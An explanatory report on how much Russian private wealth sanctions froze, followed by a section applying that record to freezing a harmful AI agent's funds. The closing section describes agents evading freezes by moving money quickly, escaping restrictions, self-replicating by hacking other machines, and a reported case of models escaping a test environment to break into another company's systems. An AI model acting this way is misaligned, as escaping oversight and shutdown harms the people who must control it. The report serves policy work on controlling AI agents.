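Switzerland had frozen 7.5 billion francs of Russian money by late November 2022. Левен's *The confiscation protocol* put this at 5 percent of all Russian assets in Swiss banks. Switzerland never tried to freeze most of the rest, so the remaining 95 percent can't all be counted as money that escaped. The percentage depends on what a government counts as frozen, and even more on the total used for comparison. For private Russian wealth, published figures can produce shares from under 2 percent to 75 percent.

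### Official totals

These totals exclude the reserves of Russia's central bank.

| Authority | Date | Private Russian assets frozen |
|---|---|---|
| EU | April 2022 | €29.5 billion |
| EU | April 2026 | over €28 billion |
| REPO task force | early 2023 | about $58 billion |
| Britain, valued once a year | 2024 | £22.5 billion |
| Britain, valued when frozen | May 2025 | £28.7 billion |
| Switzerland | November 2022 | 7.5 billion francs |
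| Switzerland | December 2023 | 5.8 billion francs |
| Switzerland | March 2025 | 7.4 billion francs |

The EU's first figure, which Rappler reported, covered bank accounts, boats, helicopters, property and art. The latest comes from the European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*. The total has barely changed in four years, although a Commission spokesman gave it as €24.1 billion at one point in between, according to Report's *Volume of frozen private Russian assets in EU exceeds €24B*. Over the same period, the list has roughly tripled to more than 2,700 people and organisations. The EU sanctioned many of the richest men in the first weeks of the war, and later additions, such as propagandists and tanker operators, probably had less money in European banks.

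The Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) task force coordinates the search for assets among the G7 countries, Australia and the EU. *Collateral Freeze* (Kuleshova and Nemtsova, 2025) cites the task force's total of $58 billion in frozen assets. That total presumably includes most of what the EU and Britain had frozen by then, since both belong to the group, so adding the three totals would count the same money twice.

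Britain has two totals for frozen assets because OFSI values them in two ways. For the yearly total, everyone who holds frozen assets must report what the assets were worth at the close of business on 30 September. OFSI also keeps a running total of assets frozen since February 2022, valued at the time of freezing and never revised. If a sanctioned person's shares were worth £100 million when frozen and are worth £40 million now, they add £40 million to the yearly total and £100 million to the running total.

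The running total is probably too high, as OFSI (2023) acknowledged, partly because it includes money that owners have since spent under licence. The yearly count is probably too low because it leaves out assets that are hard to value, such as the contents of safe deposit boxes. In March 2025 ministers announced a running total of £25 billion, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions freeze £25bn of Russian assets* (2025). The yearly count for all British sanctions programmes came to £37.1 billion in 2024, but more than a third of that was Libyan.

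### Changing values and double counting

Swiss officials have explained the changes in their total in some detail. It fell by 1.7 billion francs in 2023, mainly because securities linked to Russia lost value, according to SECO's *Ukraine*, a notice from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which runs Swiss sanctions. In the same year SECO froze another 580 million francs, and other holdings gained 280 million in value. Losses and releases must therefore have taken away about 2.6 billion:

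7.5 + 0.58 + 0.28 − 5.8 = 2.56 billion francs

The total then recovered. TASS's *Russian assets blocked in Switzerland reach $8.4 bln* (2025) quotes SECO's breakdown, which attributes 1.7 billion francs to completed investigations, 320 million to rising values and 130 million to new listings, less 510 million in releases:

5.8 + 1.7 + 0.32 + 0.13 − 0.51 = 7.44 billion francs

The investigations contributed almost a quarter of the new total. SECO finished them about two to three years after Switzerland first imposed the freeze, so a first-year count would have missed a good deal of money that Switzerland could already have frozen.

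The same asset can also appear in two countries' totals. Britain counts assets abroad if British sanctions law applies to them, so both the British and EU figures could include an account at a British bank's Paris branch. The Swiss figures are easy to confuse because two separate sums are nearly equal. SECO's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland* warns readers not to mix up that amount with the 7.5 billion francs that then belonged to sanctioned people and companies.

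In April 2022 the Commission also announced that €196 billion of transactions had been "blocked", more than six times the value of the frozen assets. This figure is a flow, like the payments processed by BNP Paribas, and may not include any frozen money, because the sender keeps the money when a bank rejects a payment. Three rejected attempts to send the same €1 million would add €3 million to the total without freezing any assets. Belgium's national total mixed deposits with transactions, according to *EU Sanctions against Russian Oligarchs and Entrepreneurs*, a briefing by the Polish research institute PISM, so the EU's €29.5 billion in frozen assets may include some transactions too.

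### Estimating all Russian offshore wealth

The largest total that people compare with these freezes is the offshore wealth of rich Russians. Owners often hide this wealth, so economists have to infer its size. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017) began their estimate in *From Soviets to Oligarchs* with Russia's trade.

Russia exported more than it imported every year from the early 1990s to 2015, by an average of nearly 10 percent of national income. A country that earns more abroad than it spends there should build up foreign assets. Russia's surpluses added up to about 230 percent of a year's national income, but by 2015 its recorded foreign assets exceeded what foreigners owned in Russia by only about 25 percent of national income.

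Russians had hidden only part of the difference. The Russian shares that foreigners bought cheaply in the 1990s rose greatly in value when the market boomed. Foreigners also earned more on their Russian investments than Russians earned on theirs abroad. The researchers accepted these recorded gains and returns as genuine, though they noted some might be disguised capital flight.

They then looked for money that had left Russia without being recorded as a foreign asset, using two items from the balance of payments, the official account of a country's dealings with the rest of the world. One is "errors and omissions", the gap between what a country should have saved abroad and what its statisticians recorded. In 2010, Russia had a surplus of $67 billion but recorded only $58 billion of foreign saving, which left $9 billion unexplained. The other is the Bank of Russia's estimate of fictitious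 transactions, such as an exporter understating the price of its oil to customs and having the buyer pay the rest into an offshore account.

The last step was to add up these yearly outflows and assume a rate of return, r, on the money already abroad:

offshore wealth = last year's offshore wealth × (1 + r) + errors and omissions + fictitious transactions

The main estimate assumes that wealth already held abroad earns a return, r, equal to the growth rate of the Russian economy. That wealth then stays constant as a share of national income, so the final total is the sum of each year's outflow as a share of that year's income. By 2015 it had reached about 85 percent of national income. A return two percentage points lower gives 55 percent, and a return two points higher gives about 100 percent. Quartz puts the main estimate at around $800 billion, which implies a range of roughly $520 billion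 to $940 billion.

Zucman had earlier used statistics on Russian bank deposits in offshore centres and also found that Russians kept about half of their financial wealth offshore. The agreement is reassuring because the data were different, although the earlier method gave a smaller total.

The task force's $58 billion is 7 percent of $800 billion, or 6 to 11 percent across the range. But this share is a poor measure of how well the freezes worked, because most owners of that wealth were never targets. Zucman told ProMarket in 2022 that a freeze on all offshore holdings above $10 million would affect 10,000 to 20,000 Russians, and he doubted that freezing the assets of a few dozen oligarchs would be very effective.

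Much of the wealth may also be offshore only on paper. Novokmet and colleagues think Russians own, through offshore accounts, a large part of what official statistics record as foreign investment in Russia. If a Cypriot company owns a Russian steelworks, Cyprus can freeze the shares in the company, but it can't stop the steelworks from operating or make its managers hand over the profits.

### The Swiss 5 percent

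The Swiss calculation replaces offshore wealth everywhere with Russian assets in a single country:

7.5 billion ÷ 150 billion = 5 percent

According to Allen's *The Russian Oligarchs' Billions Frozen In Swiss Banks*, the 150 billion francs was an upper estimate by the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* at the start of the war. The Swiss National Bank's figure at the time was about 10 billion, probably because it missed assets that Russians held through companies elsewhere. PISM's figure is higher than the newspaper's, at about $213 billion in bank deposits alone.

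According to SECO's *Ukraine* (2022), mandatory reports received by 3 June 2022 also showed 46.1 billion francs in deposits belonging to Russian nationals and to people and companies in Russia. Swissinfo's *Swiss note another slight rise in frozen Russian funds* describes this money as belonging to people who were not under sanctions, so the frozen assets have to be added to it.

| Estimate of Russian assets in Switzerland | Total | Share frozen |
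|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Bank | 10 billion francs | 75% |
| Reported deposits plus frozen assets | 53.6 billion francs | 14% |
| *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* | 150 billion francs | 5% |
| PISM | $213 billion | under 4% |

Whichever total is right, the unfrozen part did not all escape, because some of it belonged to people who weren't sanctioned. The Swiss freeze covered 1,239 people and 116 businesses, and banks had no reason to freeze the savings of Russians who weren't on the list. The reported deposits of unsanctioned Russians account for nearly a third of the 142.5 billion francs that Switzerland supposedly missed, and the authorities knew which banks held them. The rest might have been shares and funds, or money in the names of foreign companies, or the newspaper's estimate may have been too high.

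The share frozen depends on three things:

share frozen = share owned by listed people × reach × (1 − leakage)

Swiss institutions held all the money in question and had to obey the order, so reach was close to 100 percent. If listed people owned 5 percent of the 150 billion francs, Switzerland froze all of their money; if they owned 10 percent, it froze half. The true share is unknown because nobody has published how much listed people held in Switzerland before the war.

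Some money probably left before Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on 28 February 2022. Allen reports media speculation that rich Russians were withdrawing funds or putting them in relatives' names. But Peter Kunz, a law professor in Bern, thought Swiss banks would have stopped dealing with sanctioned clients as soon as the United States acted, for fear of the American authorities. The banks refused to comment.

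### The fortunes of listed people

Comparing frozen assets with the fortunes of listed people excludes wealth held by anyone not on the list. A few very large fortunes dominate the total, and most listed people add little to it. PISM found that only several dozen of the 877 people under the EU's sanctions in early 2022 were oligarchs, other business people or their relatives. The EU had listed 351 members of Russia's parliament at once that February.

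Quartz gives figures for three listed men. Alexei Mordashov had $29 billion according to Forbes and $21 billion according to Bloomberg. The British government put Alisher Usmanov and Igor Shuvalov, the head of a state development bank, at nearly $20 billion together. These three fortunes come to between $41 billion and $49 billion, so the task force's $58 billion would be:

$58 billion ÷ $49 billion = 118 percent

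$58 billion ÷ $41 billion = 141 percent

Dividing the money frozen from hundreds of people by the fortunes of only three gives an impossible share. Forbes's Russian billionaires together owned more than $400 billion, according to Novokmet and colleagues, which would make the frozen share less than 15 percent. But governments had not sanctioned all of them. If the sanctioned people owned half of that wealth, the share would be about 29 percent.

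The size of the fortunes is also uncertain. The two estimates of Mordashov's fortune differ by $8 billion, about as much as Switzerland had frozen from everyone on its list.

Alexei Mordashov's case shows why even a perfect freeze may catch only a small part of a fortune. Germany kept him from transferring TUI shares that PISM valued at €1.4 billion, or 5 to 7 percent of his wealth. Much of the rest was his stake in the steelmaker Severstal, whose main business is in Russia.

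### What was within reach

The best way to judge how well governments and banks carried out the freezes is to compare the amount frozen with the total assets that listed people held in jurisdictions required to enforce them. That total is also the hardest to find. In April 2022, the European Commission had no estimate of what oligarchs owned in the EU.

The Netherlands did have one. It estimated that about €27 billion in the country and in jurisdictions linked to it belonged to listed oligarchs, Rappler reported. PISM put the amount the Netherlands had frozen by around the same time at €392 million:

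€0.392 billion ÷ €27 billion = 1.5 percent

This looks much worse than the Swiss result, because every euro in the estimate supposedly belonged to a target. Some of the gap may come from definitions. The €392 million may not include freezes in the linked jurisdictions, and a listed person may own too small a share of a Dutch holding company for the law to freeze its assets. But even if the Netherlands could have frozen only a tenth of the €27 billion, it had frozen 15 percent of that tenth after the first weeks of the war. It may have frozen more later, as Switzerland did.

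### The uneven record within the EU

EU governments agree on whose assets to freeze, and each country then has to find the assets on its territory. The Commission doesn't adopt freezes on its own or hold any accounts. PISM collected the totals that had become public by early 2022.

| Country | Assets frozen |
|---|---|
| Belgium | €10 billion |
| Luxembourg | €2.5 billion |
| France | €850 million |
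| Italy | about €800 million |
| Netherlands | €392 million |
| Germany | €95 million |
| Lithuania | €13 million |
| Latvia | €8 million |

Belgium had frozen about a hundred times as much as Germany, whose economy is far larger. Part of the difference reflects where the assets were, since Belgium is home to the securities depository Euroclear. But many governments had published little or nothing about what they had frozen. Spain confirmed three yachts and a few properties, and Austria gave no figure. By 8 April, only about half of the 27 member states had told the Commission what they had frozen, although the law required them to.

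PISM blamed ownership records and a shortage of staff. Officials could look up who owned a bank account or a company, but often could not find out who really owned a house. Company registers were often opaque, and many countries had not properly implemented a 2018 EU law meant to fix this. Only some states, including France, Italy and the Netherlands, had institutions able to enforce financial sanctions. The low Dutch total suggests that such institutions were not enough.

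More countries reported freezes over the following months. By early 2023, seven states, including Austria, accounted for 90 percent of the oligarchs' assets frozen in the EU, according to Левен. The Commission also set up a "Freeze and Seize" task force with a contact point in every member state, and a website where whistleblowers could report hidden assets. National authorities still carry out the investigations. RUSI's *Sanctions are a National Priority but Where is the Data*, an October 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, says that enforcement continues to vary widely and that the EU has no central public record of investigations, fines or convictions.

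Britain has improved its records more. In November 2024 it extended reporting duties to art dealers, letting agencies, insolvency practitioners and sellers of other expensive goods, who may come across an oligarch's property before any bank does. The latest yearly reports, due on 30 November 2026, must cover assets abroad that are subject to British sanctions, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 30, 2026* (2026).

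OFSI also set up a team to check whether licence holders follow the terms of their licences. OFSI's public penalties have been modest, though. RUSI counted 21 concluded enforcement actions since 2019. Eleven ended with no fine or a fine of £50,000 or less, and 13 began with firms reporting themselves. Only three fines exceeded £1 million, two of them in 2026.

Better reporting raises the official total even if nothing new is frozen, because it adds assets that holders had already frozen but not declared. The Swiss investigations are stronger evidence of progress because they found another 1.7 billion francs to freeze.

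A court ruling may make it harder to freeze company assets in the EU. On 3 September 2026, the EU's top court held that national authorities need solid, objective proof that somebody controls a company before they freeze its assets, according to Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026). Autocratic rule in Russia is not enough evidence by itself. The ruling protects firms with no real tie to a listed person, but it also helps owners who have hidden their control well.

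### Ordinary investors whose money was caught

The freezes also caught money belonging to people no government had accused of anything. Kuleshova and Nemtsova studied Russians who had bought foreign shares and bonds before the war. They wrote their report for the Boris Nemtsov Foundation to persuade European officials to address the problem. The researchers state that they have no frozen assets themselves.

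The money was frozen because Russians held foreign securities through a chain of intermediaries. An investor in Kazan bought a foreign share through a Russian broker, which often held it through Russia's National Settlement Depository. The depository had accounts at Euroclear and its Luxembourg competitor, Clearstream. In March 2022, Clearstream blocked the depository's account and Euroclear stopped settling trades in roubles. On 3 June, the EU put the depository on its sanctions list because of the depository's key role in Russia's financial system. The listing froze the depository's accounts at both companies. The investor in Kazan still owned the share but could no longer sell it or collect the dividends.

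American sanctions had a similar effect in November 2023, when OFAC blocked the St. Petersburg Exchange, where Russians traded foreign shares, and the exchange suspended that trading. Kuleshova and Nemtsova point out that the shares held there were not always legally frozen, but investors could hardly sell them.

A large Russian broker gave the researchers anonymised data on 233,475 clients with 80.9 billion roubles of frozen assets, a little under $1 billion. The average client had lost access to:

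80.9 billion roubles ÷ 233,475 = about 346,500 roubles

The average is roughly $4,000 per client, although a few large portfolios could have raised it well above what a typical client had. The broker insisted on anonymity, so outsiders can't check the data. But the data cover every affected client in its records, whether or not they wanted to complain.

The researchers also surveyed 851 affected people between July and September 2025, and interviewed nine investors and nine experts. They recruited survey respondents through social media and Telegram channels, including some for people with frozen assets. They acknowledge that this overrepresented emigrants, critics of the Russian government, and educated and wealthy people. The survey is therefore good evidence that such investors exist, but not of how typical they are.

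The study's introduction puts the number of people who lost access to their money in the millions, while a later passage puts it in the tens of thousands. Data from one broker are enough to rule out the lower figure but not to confirm the higher one. The researchers asked the Belgian Treasury, Euroclear and Clearstream for the amount of blocked assets in each category and received no reply.

If a country counts everything in the depository's frozen accounts as a sanctioned company's property, its official total includes the savings of unsanctioned investors, which makes the share of oligarchs' wealth it has frozen look higher than it is. OFSI says Russia's attempts to move securities out of the depository have complicated its own running total, so the British figure evidently includes some of these holdings.

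Owners can apply to get their assets back, but they must show that the assets are theirs and that no sanctioned person benefits. One of the experts in the study, an entrepreneur who had done business in both Russia and the EU, had been trying to unfreeze his own assets for more than two and a half years.

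## What the sanctions record implies for freezing an AI agent's money

A freeze that catches half of an oligarch's fortune is still a real penalty. But a state freezing a harmful AI agent's money would be trying to stop the agent, and half its money might be enough to keep it running. An agent can also move money within seconds at any hour. However, nearly all recorded spending by agents is in one stablecoin, USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze.

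### Denton's proposal for an off-switch

Denton works in the Bank of England's payments division, but his 2025 article gave his own views. It began with the problem that an AI agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, so there may be no single machine to turn off. Such an agent is more capable if it has money, because it can hire people, buy computing power or advertise.

Denton argued that payments are easier to control than software. Officials can measure payments, and most pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging firms that can see and refuse them. Governments already make these firms identify their customers and stop unlawful transfers. Denton thought the same system could work against AI agents even if it was imperfect, because an AI system with no access to finance cannot act "at a meaningful scale" in today's economy.

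He wanted the powers to exist before anyone needed them. Agents' wallets would be registered and have spending limits. Firms would flag unusual payments, and in a high-risk situation an authority could immediately deny service to an agent. He left open whether that authority should be a central bank, another regulator or a new body. People would keep control of their own money, and governments could relax the rules if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

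The sanctions record supports preparing a freeze before it is needed. President Carter had an order ready when Iran threatened to withdraw its deposits, and in 2011 the Treasury found Libya's money, most of it at one bank, before having to freeze it. In 2022 the allies announced the freeze on Russia's reserves before they had written it, but most of the money stayed in place over the weekend because markets were closed. A weekend would not give the same protection if an AI agent held cryptocurrency, because those markets stay open.

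Denton's claim about concentration holds only if the large firms all obey the same governments. Russia lost access to its euros and dollars but kept its yuan, and customers of a Russian bank removed from SWIFT could switch to one that was still connected.

He acknowledged that an agent could hold cryptocurrency outside the banking system, but argued that most buying and hiring still involves regulated payments. An agent would also usually have to change its crypto into ordinary money at some point, he said. He expected a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to dominate even a decentralised system. The stablecoin market, which Circle and Tether lead, has so far matched that expectation.

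### Why Marino and Juels doubt it

Marino and Juels (2026) are more pessimistic in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*. The state can watch and stop payments at a bank, but the designers of blockchains set out to remove any such point of control. Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain payment, and an address doesn't reveal its owner's name. An agent can also use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met. Because the contract guarantees payment, a stranger might work for an anonymous agent without trusting it.

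Marino and Juels write that blockchain "accounts can never be frozen", which is wrong if taken literally. Tether froze Garantex's wallets, and Marino and Juels also say that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens and that exchanges, and companies that hold customers' keys, can stop payments. Their more defensible claim is that an agent may learn to avoid all these companies, and then nobody could prevent it from spending. The Bybit theft supports this claim for coins without an issuer, since more than 96 percent of the stolen money was still unfrozen two months later.

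Their remedies resemble Denton's. They want developers to test how an agent behaves with cryptocurrency before giving it any, and to impose spending limits or require a second signature on payments. They also suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval when a payment looks abnormal. Most of these safeguards have to be in place before the agent gets the money.

### Both sides of the IC3 survey

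The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a consortium of university researchers, released *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* on 8 June 2026, according to the University of Bern (2026). Juels was one of its two editors, so it is not an independent check on his paper with Marino.

The survey has a section on "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. On a decentralised network, no operator can suspend the agent or reverse its payments, and it gets a bad reputation only after the damage is done. The survey therefore favours automatic controls, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast.

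A later chapter rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent independent. A wallet only lets the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval. It doesn't enable the agent to make its own decisions or to resist being shut down, which the chapter treats as separate abilities, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off.

An agent is hard to stop mainly because of where it runs, and its wallet contributes by paying for the machines, so the two chapters are consistent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experimental agent on the Solana blockchain that can still be stopped in several ways, although since 2 August 2026 nobody has been able to change the programs that govern it. It halts if its wallet runs out of money, and its operator can stop it by shutting down a supporting computer or withholding a signature.

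### How agents hold and spend money in late 2026

Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that the American exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent asks a website for something, such as a search result, and the site replies with a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment, and the site delivers. The agent needs no account with the seller. Usually, a developer puts USDC into the wallet and the agent spends it without asking for approval each time. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) compares this arrangement to an allowance.

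By the third quarter of 2026, x402 had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Over 87 percent of them were for less than ten cents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* estimates the total value at $15 million after adjustments, while OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count of $73 million for the year to April 2026.

Much of this payment activity may not involve AI. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments across three blockchains, worth $52.7 million in total and 26 cents on average, and concluded that agents did not account for most of the volume. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that an interested party can manufacture payments, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents are buying things.

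*AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that USDC settles 98.8 percent of agents' payments. If agents also kept their savings in USDC, one company could freeze almost all of that money. This would be an even greater concentration than Libya's money at one bank.

But agents might save in a different currency from the one they spend. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute put 36 AI models through 9,000 scenarios involving money. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53 percent of cases and Bitcoin for long-term savings in 79 percent. The institute promotes Bitcoin, and models may not choose the same way in a made-up scenario as they would with real money. If an agent did make these choices with real money, freezing USDC would block its spending money but miss its savings.

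Companies are also building controls into agents' wallets. Circle's *Agent wallets* explains that the agent never sees the keys and that every transfer goes through sanctions screening before it reaches the blockchain. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) reports that the MetaMask Agent Wallet, launched in June for 200 early users, has daily spending limits and lists of approved recipients. The broker Robinhood began letting agents trade shares in May, so a regulated firm holds the assets those agents manage. A state could freeze any of these accounts fairly easily, but a developer who accepts such controls would probably also switch off a harmful agent when asked.

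Most agents' wallets probably hold little at any one time. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first spending fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of active wallets that met the study's criteria received another deposit within 30 days. Freezing one of these wallets might catch only a few dollars, so stopping whoever was refilling it would matter more.

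### Freezes so far

No government appears to have publicly frozen an autonomous agent's own money, and governments have had little occasion to do so. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments*, a May 2026 entry in its AI incident monitor, recorded no harm from the payments, though it noted the dependence on USDC and gaps in regulation. Many supposed agents may not be autonomous. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on an IC3 study of more than 1,900 projects, which found no clear evidence that most agent platforms trade on their own.

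The closest precedents involve ordinary USDC wallets. On 23 March 2026 Circle froze 16 of them at once, without notice, under a sealed order from a US civil court. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) says they belonged to working businesses such as casinos and payment processors, none of them under sanctions. One address was part of a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains for many users. Circle released one of the wallets two days after the freeze, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026).

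A Wisconsin court also ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a fraudster had taken from a local man. The money was in a private wallet, and Circle complied immediately, according to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*.

Circle can be much slower when it has no court order. After a theft from the crypto platform Drift, more than $280 million in USDC moved in over 100 transactions within about six hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*. An emergency involving an AI agent would probably resemble this theft more than the Wisconsin case, unless a court or regulator had already prepared an order.

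### An agent compared with a sanctioned person

An AI agent could get less warning of a freeze than an oligarch. Western governments publicly threatened Russia's rich for weeks before listing them, and a listing publicly names its target. A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without that publicity. But the first freeze would alert the agent, so the authorities would have to block all its known accounts at the same time, as Circle did with the 16 wallets. Publishing a listing before the freeze would be a mistake, because software can read OFAC's data files as soon as they appear.

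How quickly a freeze takes effect depends on the institution holding the money, and an AI agent's bank or stablecoin issuer is no faster than an oligarch's. Wise took 17 hours to suspend a listed person's account, and Tether's freezes had a median internal delay of 5.3 hours. An agent can do more than a person before the freeze takes effect. A final USDC payment takes about two seconds on Base and 400 milliseconds on Solana, according to Crypto Valley Journal. MidFirst Bank's listed customers could also send money quickly, but 84 minutes passed before the first of their large payments. An agent monitoring its own accounts might react within seconds, at any hour.

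Sanctions lists name people, companies and other organisations, but an agent may have no legal identity to list. According to the IC3 survey, when an agent funds and runs services by itself, it is unclear who counts as the operator and whom the law would reach. Wu thinks existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but sees no settled answer for agents released by anonymous developers.

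Lawmakers have started to close part of this gap. Under a new California law, those who develop, modify or use an AI system generally can't escape civil liability just because it acted autonomously, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). This gives known developers a reason to help freeze an agent's funds, but it doesn't help when the developer is unknown.

The American blocking law at issue in *Van Loon v. Treasury* also requires a foreign interest in the property. If an agent's developer were American, or nobody could say who owned the agent's money, the Treasury might not be able to block the money under that law. A court with other legal grounds could still order a freeze, as the Wisconsin court did. The lack of a named owner would matter more after the freeze, because banks screen for names and the 50 percent rule depends on knowing who the owner is.

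A freeze could probably reach a large share of the money held by the agents in use today, given how much they rely on USDC. It is unknown how much a freeze could reach if an agent had escaped its developer, since nobody has observed such an agent with substantial savings.

Transfers that escape a freeze are harder to undo when the target is an agent. Germany could treat Mordashov's transfer of his TUI shares as having no effect, but nobody can cancel a completed blockchain payment. The blockchain does show where USDC has gone, though, and Circle can freeze it at the next address. An agent also has no career or liberty to lose, so the fear of punishment that made large banks obey sanctions would not restrain it, though it might restrain the people and companies that deal with the agent.

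### An illustrative freeze

A simple example shows how much the delay matters. All of these figures are assumptions:

- The agent has $100,000, and the authorities know all its accounts.
- Companies that will obey a freeze hold or control 85 percent of the money. The other 15 percent is out of reach throughout.
- Once alerted, the agent moves half of the reachable money that remains out of reach every hour.
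- All the companies block the accounts at the same moment, and none of the money comes back.

If they act *t* hours after the alert, the amount frozen is:

$85,000 × 0.5^t

| Time between alert and block | Amount frozen | Share of the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $85,000 | 85% |
| 10 minutes | $75,700 | 76% |
| 84 minutes, as at MidFirst | $32,200 | 32% |
| 5.3 hours, Tether's median delay | $2,200 | 2% |
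| 24 hours | less than one cent | almost 0% |

In this example, speed matters more than reach. With a delay of 84 minutes, raising reach from 85 to 95 percent would increase the share frozen by only four percentage points. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would increase it by more than 43 points.

The hourly rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. An agent free to send everything in one payment could empty its accounts in seconds, leaving nothing to freeze after any warning. But if wallet providers let the agent send no more than $1,000 in any 24 hours, a block a full day after the alert would still freeze $84,000. Such a spending limit would protect more of the money than even a very fast freeze, which supports Denton, Marino and Juels's view that controls should be in place beforehand. However, it works only on wallets whose providers enforce it.

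Freezing an agent's money also depends heavily on knowing which accounts it uses. The data company Bitquery points out that a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI is behind a wallet. OFAC took more than four years to connect Heritage Trust's assets to Kerimov and notify the trust, even though it had his name and a nephew to trace.

### What the remaining money could buy

Even the best result in the table leaves the agent with $15,000. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cite an AI system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, the money would last:

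$15,000 ÷ $1 an hour = 15,000 hours, or 625 days

After an 84-minute delay, the agent would have about $67,800, enough to run for more than seven years at a dollar an hour. A more capable model would cost more, and an agent running 1,000 copies at that rate would use up $15,000 in 15 hours. A freeze could therefore limit an agent's size long before it stopped the agent. This fits Denton's claim about acting at a meaningful scale, but a freeze alone could not do everything the term "kill switch" implies.

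The agent also needs sellers who will accept its money. Buying answers from AI models is the largest category of spending through x402 on Base, and American wallets make 88.1 percent of those payments, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). That figure doesn't show where the sellers are, but the leading model companies are American, with bank accounts and much to lose by defying the authorities. The large cloud companies are in the same position. Wu notes that when Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Coinbase and several other crypto platforms went down within minutes, although the blockchains kept working.

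Governments could tell the main sellers of computing to refuse an agent's business, much as the United States pressed foreign banks to refuse Russian payments. Large sellers would probably comply. A small foreign seller with no American customers might be as hard to deter as Keremet Bank was, though it would have less computing to sell.

If the authorities can find the company hosting an AI agent, they may not need to freeze the agent's money. Qu and colleagues observe that shutting down the host stops an agent that depends on it, however much money the agent has. A freeze is most useful when investigators know the wallet but not the machine. Even then, they have to choose between freezing the wallet and watching it, because the agent's next payment might lead them to its host, and a freeze would end the payments and alert the agent.

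Freezing an agent's money won't stop it if it doesn't pay for its computing. The IC3 survey concluded that AI models could not yet copy themselves onto outside machines without help, partly because cloud companies check customers' identities. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), published a month before the survey, found that models can do this by breaking into other computers. Alston & Bird describe a reported case from 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without step-by-step human direction. An agent running on hijacked computers would have no computing bill, so it could keep running after a state froze all its money.
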